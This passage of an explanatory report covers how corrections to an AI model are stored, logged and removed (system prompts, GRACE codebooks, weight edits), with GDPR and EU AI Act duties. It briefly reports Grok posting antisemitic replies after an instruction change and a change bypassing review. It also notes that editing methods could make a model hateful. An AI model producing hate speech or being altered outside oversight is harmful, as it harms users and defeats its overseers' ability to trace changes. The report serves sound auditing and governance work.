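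The comparison does support the more limited point that xAI could remove one piece of text, while OpenAI had to return the whole model to an earlier state. OpenAI's first response was also a text change, made before the rollback began. But both companies could act only after somebody noticed the fault. Edit 417 was in force for 14 months, and a faster undo command would have shortened that by at most a few hours.

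A system prompt has no lookup, so every instruction accompanies every question, a weakness that the stores in the earlier sections were designed to avoid. This is how an instruction about South Africa could affect an answer about baseball. In a store like SERAC or GRACE, a bad edit should affect only questions that match it. Even so, companies also put factual edits in system prompts. Platformer describes one in the prompt of Anthropic's Claude. The model's training data ended in October 2024, so the prompt included the fact that Donald Trump was president.

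Even when instructions are readable, it may take testing to find which ones cause a problem. In July 2025, Grok began posting antisemitic replies after a code update added old instructions to its prompt. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot. According to the company's statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), staff ran repeated tests with parts of the instructions removed and identified three passages as the main causes. One told Grok to reply "just like a human" and keep the exchange engaging. A reader would probably not have expected this instruction to encourage hate speech.

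By then xAI was publishing its prompts, but the software developer Simon Willison found that another of the three passages was missing from the published history. He criticised the company for updating that history by hand. The old instructions had entered through a code change, which may be why the published record lacked them. The shop's log could have the same gap if someone added a correction directly to the running system. Its software should log every change to the store automatically.

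Outsiders often have no prompt history to check. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that Anthropic and xAI published system prompts, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta did not for their leading systems. Anthropic's published prompts didn't cover use of its models through its API.

### The case for transparent editors

When Hartvigsen and colleagues argue that weight edits are hard to trace, they are discussing misuse. They write that somebody could use any editing method, including GRACE, to make a model more hateful. But they see "transparent editors" such as GRACE as a promising way to let people find out what somebody has changed.

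The contrast between GRACE and weight edits is real but has narrowed, because researchers can now sometimes recover an edit's answer from the weights alone. With GRACE, an investigator at least has a list of entries to test one by one.

This helps only people who can see the codebook, which excludes a customer who suspects tampering. An employee who can change the codebook may also be able to change the log. In the Grok incident in May, somebody bypassed an existing review process. If the shop wants its log to expose unauthorised edits, the people who can edit the codebook shouldn't be able to alter old log records.

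Transparency also leaves four practical problems. Removing some edits would bring back information they were hiding, and some corrections imply other changes that the edit doesn't make. The other two problems arise when the shop changes its base model or trains the corrections into it.

### Removing an edit can expose what it hid

Suppose the base model learned a former employee's private phone number during training, and correction 640 makes the assistant refuse to give it out. The number is still in the weights. If the staff delete correction 640, the assistant may give out the number again, even though the deletion is clean by the definition used for edit 417.

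Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how well editing methods hide existing knowledge in *Editing as Unlearning*. They took 40 factual questions that a model could already answer and edited each answer to a refusal. They measured the share of the old answer's words that still appeared in the model's reply, from 0 to 1. Before editing, Llama 2 scored 0.82 and Mistral 0.86 on these facts. A good method should give a low score on the hidden facts and a high score on the others.

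| Questions | GRACE | WISE | AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, hidden facts | 0.65 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| Llama 2, hidden facts, rephrased | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| Llama 2, other facts | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Mistral, hidden facts | 0.93 | 0.05 | 0.26 |
| Mistral, other facts | 0.82 | 0.13 | 0.66 |

GRACE hid little of the old knowledge even on the exact questions edited, and almost none when they were reworded. When Li and colleagues trained both models on invented contracts and then tried to hide some of the facts in them, GRACE had no effect and scored 1.00 each time. This is surprisingly poor for a method that scored 0.93 on reliability in the WISE paper, so the settings may be partly responsible. WISE hid nearly everything in Mistral but also ruined the model's answers to other questions.

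Li and colleagues didn't test whether deleting the suppressing edits would bring back what they suppressed. With GRACE it should, because the base weights never changed. Leaving those weights unchanged makes an external edit easy to undo, but also a poor way to erase knowledge. AlphaEdit changes the weights and did better here, but it may not erase knowledge either, since dropping the strongest parts of an edited matrix brought back many of the original answers.

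The shop could lose correction 640 by accident. Restoring a snapshot taken before the correction, or a fault that stopped the store from loading, would bring the phone number back. The log should mark edits like this one as suppressing information, and the assistant should stop answering if the store is unavailable. The shop also shouldn't tell the former employee that it has erased the number.

### Consequences that an edit does not reach

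Hartvigsen and colleagues acknowledge that GRACE edits facts in isolation. If someone changes a model's answer about the latest pandemic in the United States from swine flu to COVID, its answer about the second-to-last pandemic stays the same.

The new refund rule has consequences of this kind. A customer might ask whether the shop allows longer for refunds or for exchanges. The wrong correction gave refunds 60 days, against 45 for exchanges, but the real refund period is 30 days, so exchanges have longer. A codebook entry for "30 days" won't change the model's answer unless the question happens to fall within the entry's radius, and even then the model may reply "30 days".

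A text store has an advantage here because the model can compare 30 with 45 and work out the answer if the lookup fetches both rules. With a codebook, the staff would need a separate edit for each consequence they can think of. Those extra edits make removal harder, because they stay in force when the original is deleted. A log field such as "follows from 417" would let the staff find all the edits that depend on edit 417.

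Isolation helps somewhat during removal, because a codebook entry that never changed the answers to related questions leaves no wrong conclusions behind in the model. Weight edits can also fail to change related answers. ROME could change a fact but leave the model wrong about the same relationship when asked in reverse.

### When the base model changes

Hartvigsen and colleagues present GRACE as a way to make urgent fixes between larger rounds of retraining, so they expected shops like this one to change models eventually. When a shop does, its old vector keys stop matching, and the staff have to rebuild the codebook from the log.

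Replaying all 1,000 edits would take about one and a half to three and a half hours, at the five to 13 seconds per edit estimated earlier. A correction needs no entry if the new model already gives the corrected answer. Text entries carry over, but the staff should test them, since the new model may respond differently to the same sentence.

Investigating an old answer also requires the old model. Suppose a customer brings in a year-old screenshot, and the provider has since withdrawn the model version that gave the answer. The staff could still see in the log which entry fired, but they couldn't rerun the question to test whether that entry caused the answer. Platformer reports that researchers have questioned the industry's habit of withdrawing old models without notice. The shop can partly make up for this by running the disable-and-rerun test on important entries before it changes models,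 and keeping the results.

A company may also decide to move its corrections into the weights, for example by including them in the training data for its next model. One reason is that storing them outside the weights can slow the model down. In Hartvigsen and colleagues' test, a small model took 1.32 times as long to answer on average with GRACE, although the delay didn't increase as the codebook grew.

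Training corrections into the model ends the shop's ability to remove them one at a time. If version 3 of the model learns "60 days" in training, it will still give that answer after the shop deletes the old entry. The test for clean deletion would miss the problem because the reference system would also use version 3 as its base model. Both systems would answer "60 days", so every pair of answers would match.

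The staff would then have to suppress the answer with a new edit or use one of the less precise methods for changing weights. They should therefore check every correction against the shop's current policies before adding it to the training data, and record which corrections went into which version. If they kept the earlier model and its store, they could at least go back to that version and remove edit 417 alone.

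### Erasing an edit while keeping a record

Suppose edit 512 contained a customer's home address and the customer asks the shop to erase it. Such rights are set out in the third chapter of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which Luxembourg's data protection authority, the CNPD, reproduces in *CHAPTER III*. Article 17 requires an organisation to erase personal data without undue delay in certain cases, for example if it no longer needs the data or has processed them unlawfully. The organisation has one month to tell the person what it has done, and can extend this by two months if necessary. It must also tell anyone it disclosed the data to about the erasure, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

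A log that keeps the full text of every deleted edit would break this rule for edit 512. Edit 417 has no personal data, but its record may name the employee who requested it, and the query log contains many customers' conversations.

Article 17 of the GDPR has exceptions for data that an organisation needs to meet a legal obligation or deal with a legal claim. The exception for legal claims could cover the conversation behind the screenshot while the customer disputes the refund. Article 18 provides a rough equivalent of switching off an entry before deleting it. If a customer disputes the accuracy of personal data, they can demand that the organisation store the data but mostly stop using it while checking its accuracy.

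*Article 12* of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs should help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor it in use.

This duty doesn't apply yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, an amendment moved the rules for one group of high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. This group includes systems used in employment, education and credit assessment, according to National Law Review, and its rules would otherwise have applied from 2 August 2026. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. An ordinary refund assistant shouldn't fall into either group, but the shop could face the duty if it used the same model to screen job applicants.

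The two laws conflict less than they first appear to. Article 12 of the AI Act requires a record of events and doesn't mention the text of edits, so a company could log that edit 512 changed on a certain date without keeping the address. Article 19, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. The conflict is greater for remote biometric identification, where the log must include the input data that produced a match, such as an image of someone's face.

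Logs that meet Article 12 of the EU AI Act might not be enough to trace an edit. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* finds that current logs typically contain inputs, outputs, times, tool calls, model versions and errors. An edit to an external store can change the model's answers without changing the model version, so the log also needs to include the version of the store.

The staff can reconcile the two duties by redacting the record of edit 512. They keep its identifier, dates and row numbers, and remove the prompt, the answer and any vectors made from them. A later replay still works, because it would leave out the deleted edit anyway. But redaction makes checking harder, because nobody can search for an address that the shop no longer has. The staff should therefore finish testing the deletion before they redact the record, and then replace any snapshots that contain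 the address.

A hash, a short code calculated from the address, would let them recognise the address if it turned up again. But anyone with a list of local addresses could also identify it by calculating the code for each one and finding the match.

Another method is to encrypt the text of each record with its own key. Destroying the key then makes the text unreadable in the log and in every backup, without altering the log. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls this cryptographic erase, and its guidelines also cover how to destroy the keys and when it may be acceptable for an outside party to manage them. The method fails if a copy of the key survives. It also doesn't affect text already copied or derived from the record, such as a summary that an agent wrote from it.

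It remains uncertain whether encrypted text without a key counts as erased in law. The closest official guidance concerns blockchains, shared records that are designed to resist alteration. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) adopted the final version of its *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026) in July 2026. In *EDPB finalises guidelines on GDPR and blockchain*, the law firm Slaughter and May criticises the guidelines for not giving further guidance on when encryption or hashing makes data effectively anonymous.

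In its draft guidelines, EDPB (2025) advised against storing personal data in a blockchain if this conflicts with data protection principles. The draft acknowledged that deleting data from a blockchain might be technically impracticable, according to PPC Land's *European data watchdog issues blockchain processing guidelines*. The shop would have trouble claiming this about its own log, because it controls the log and could rewrite it. A safer design is to put only identifiers, dates and row numbers in the permanent log, and keep the text in a separate table from which the staff can delete it.
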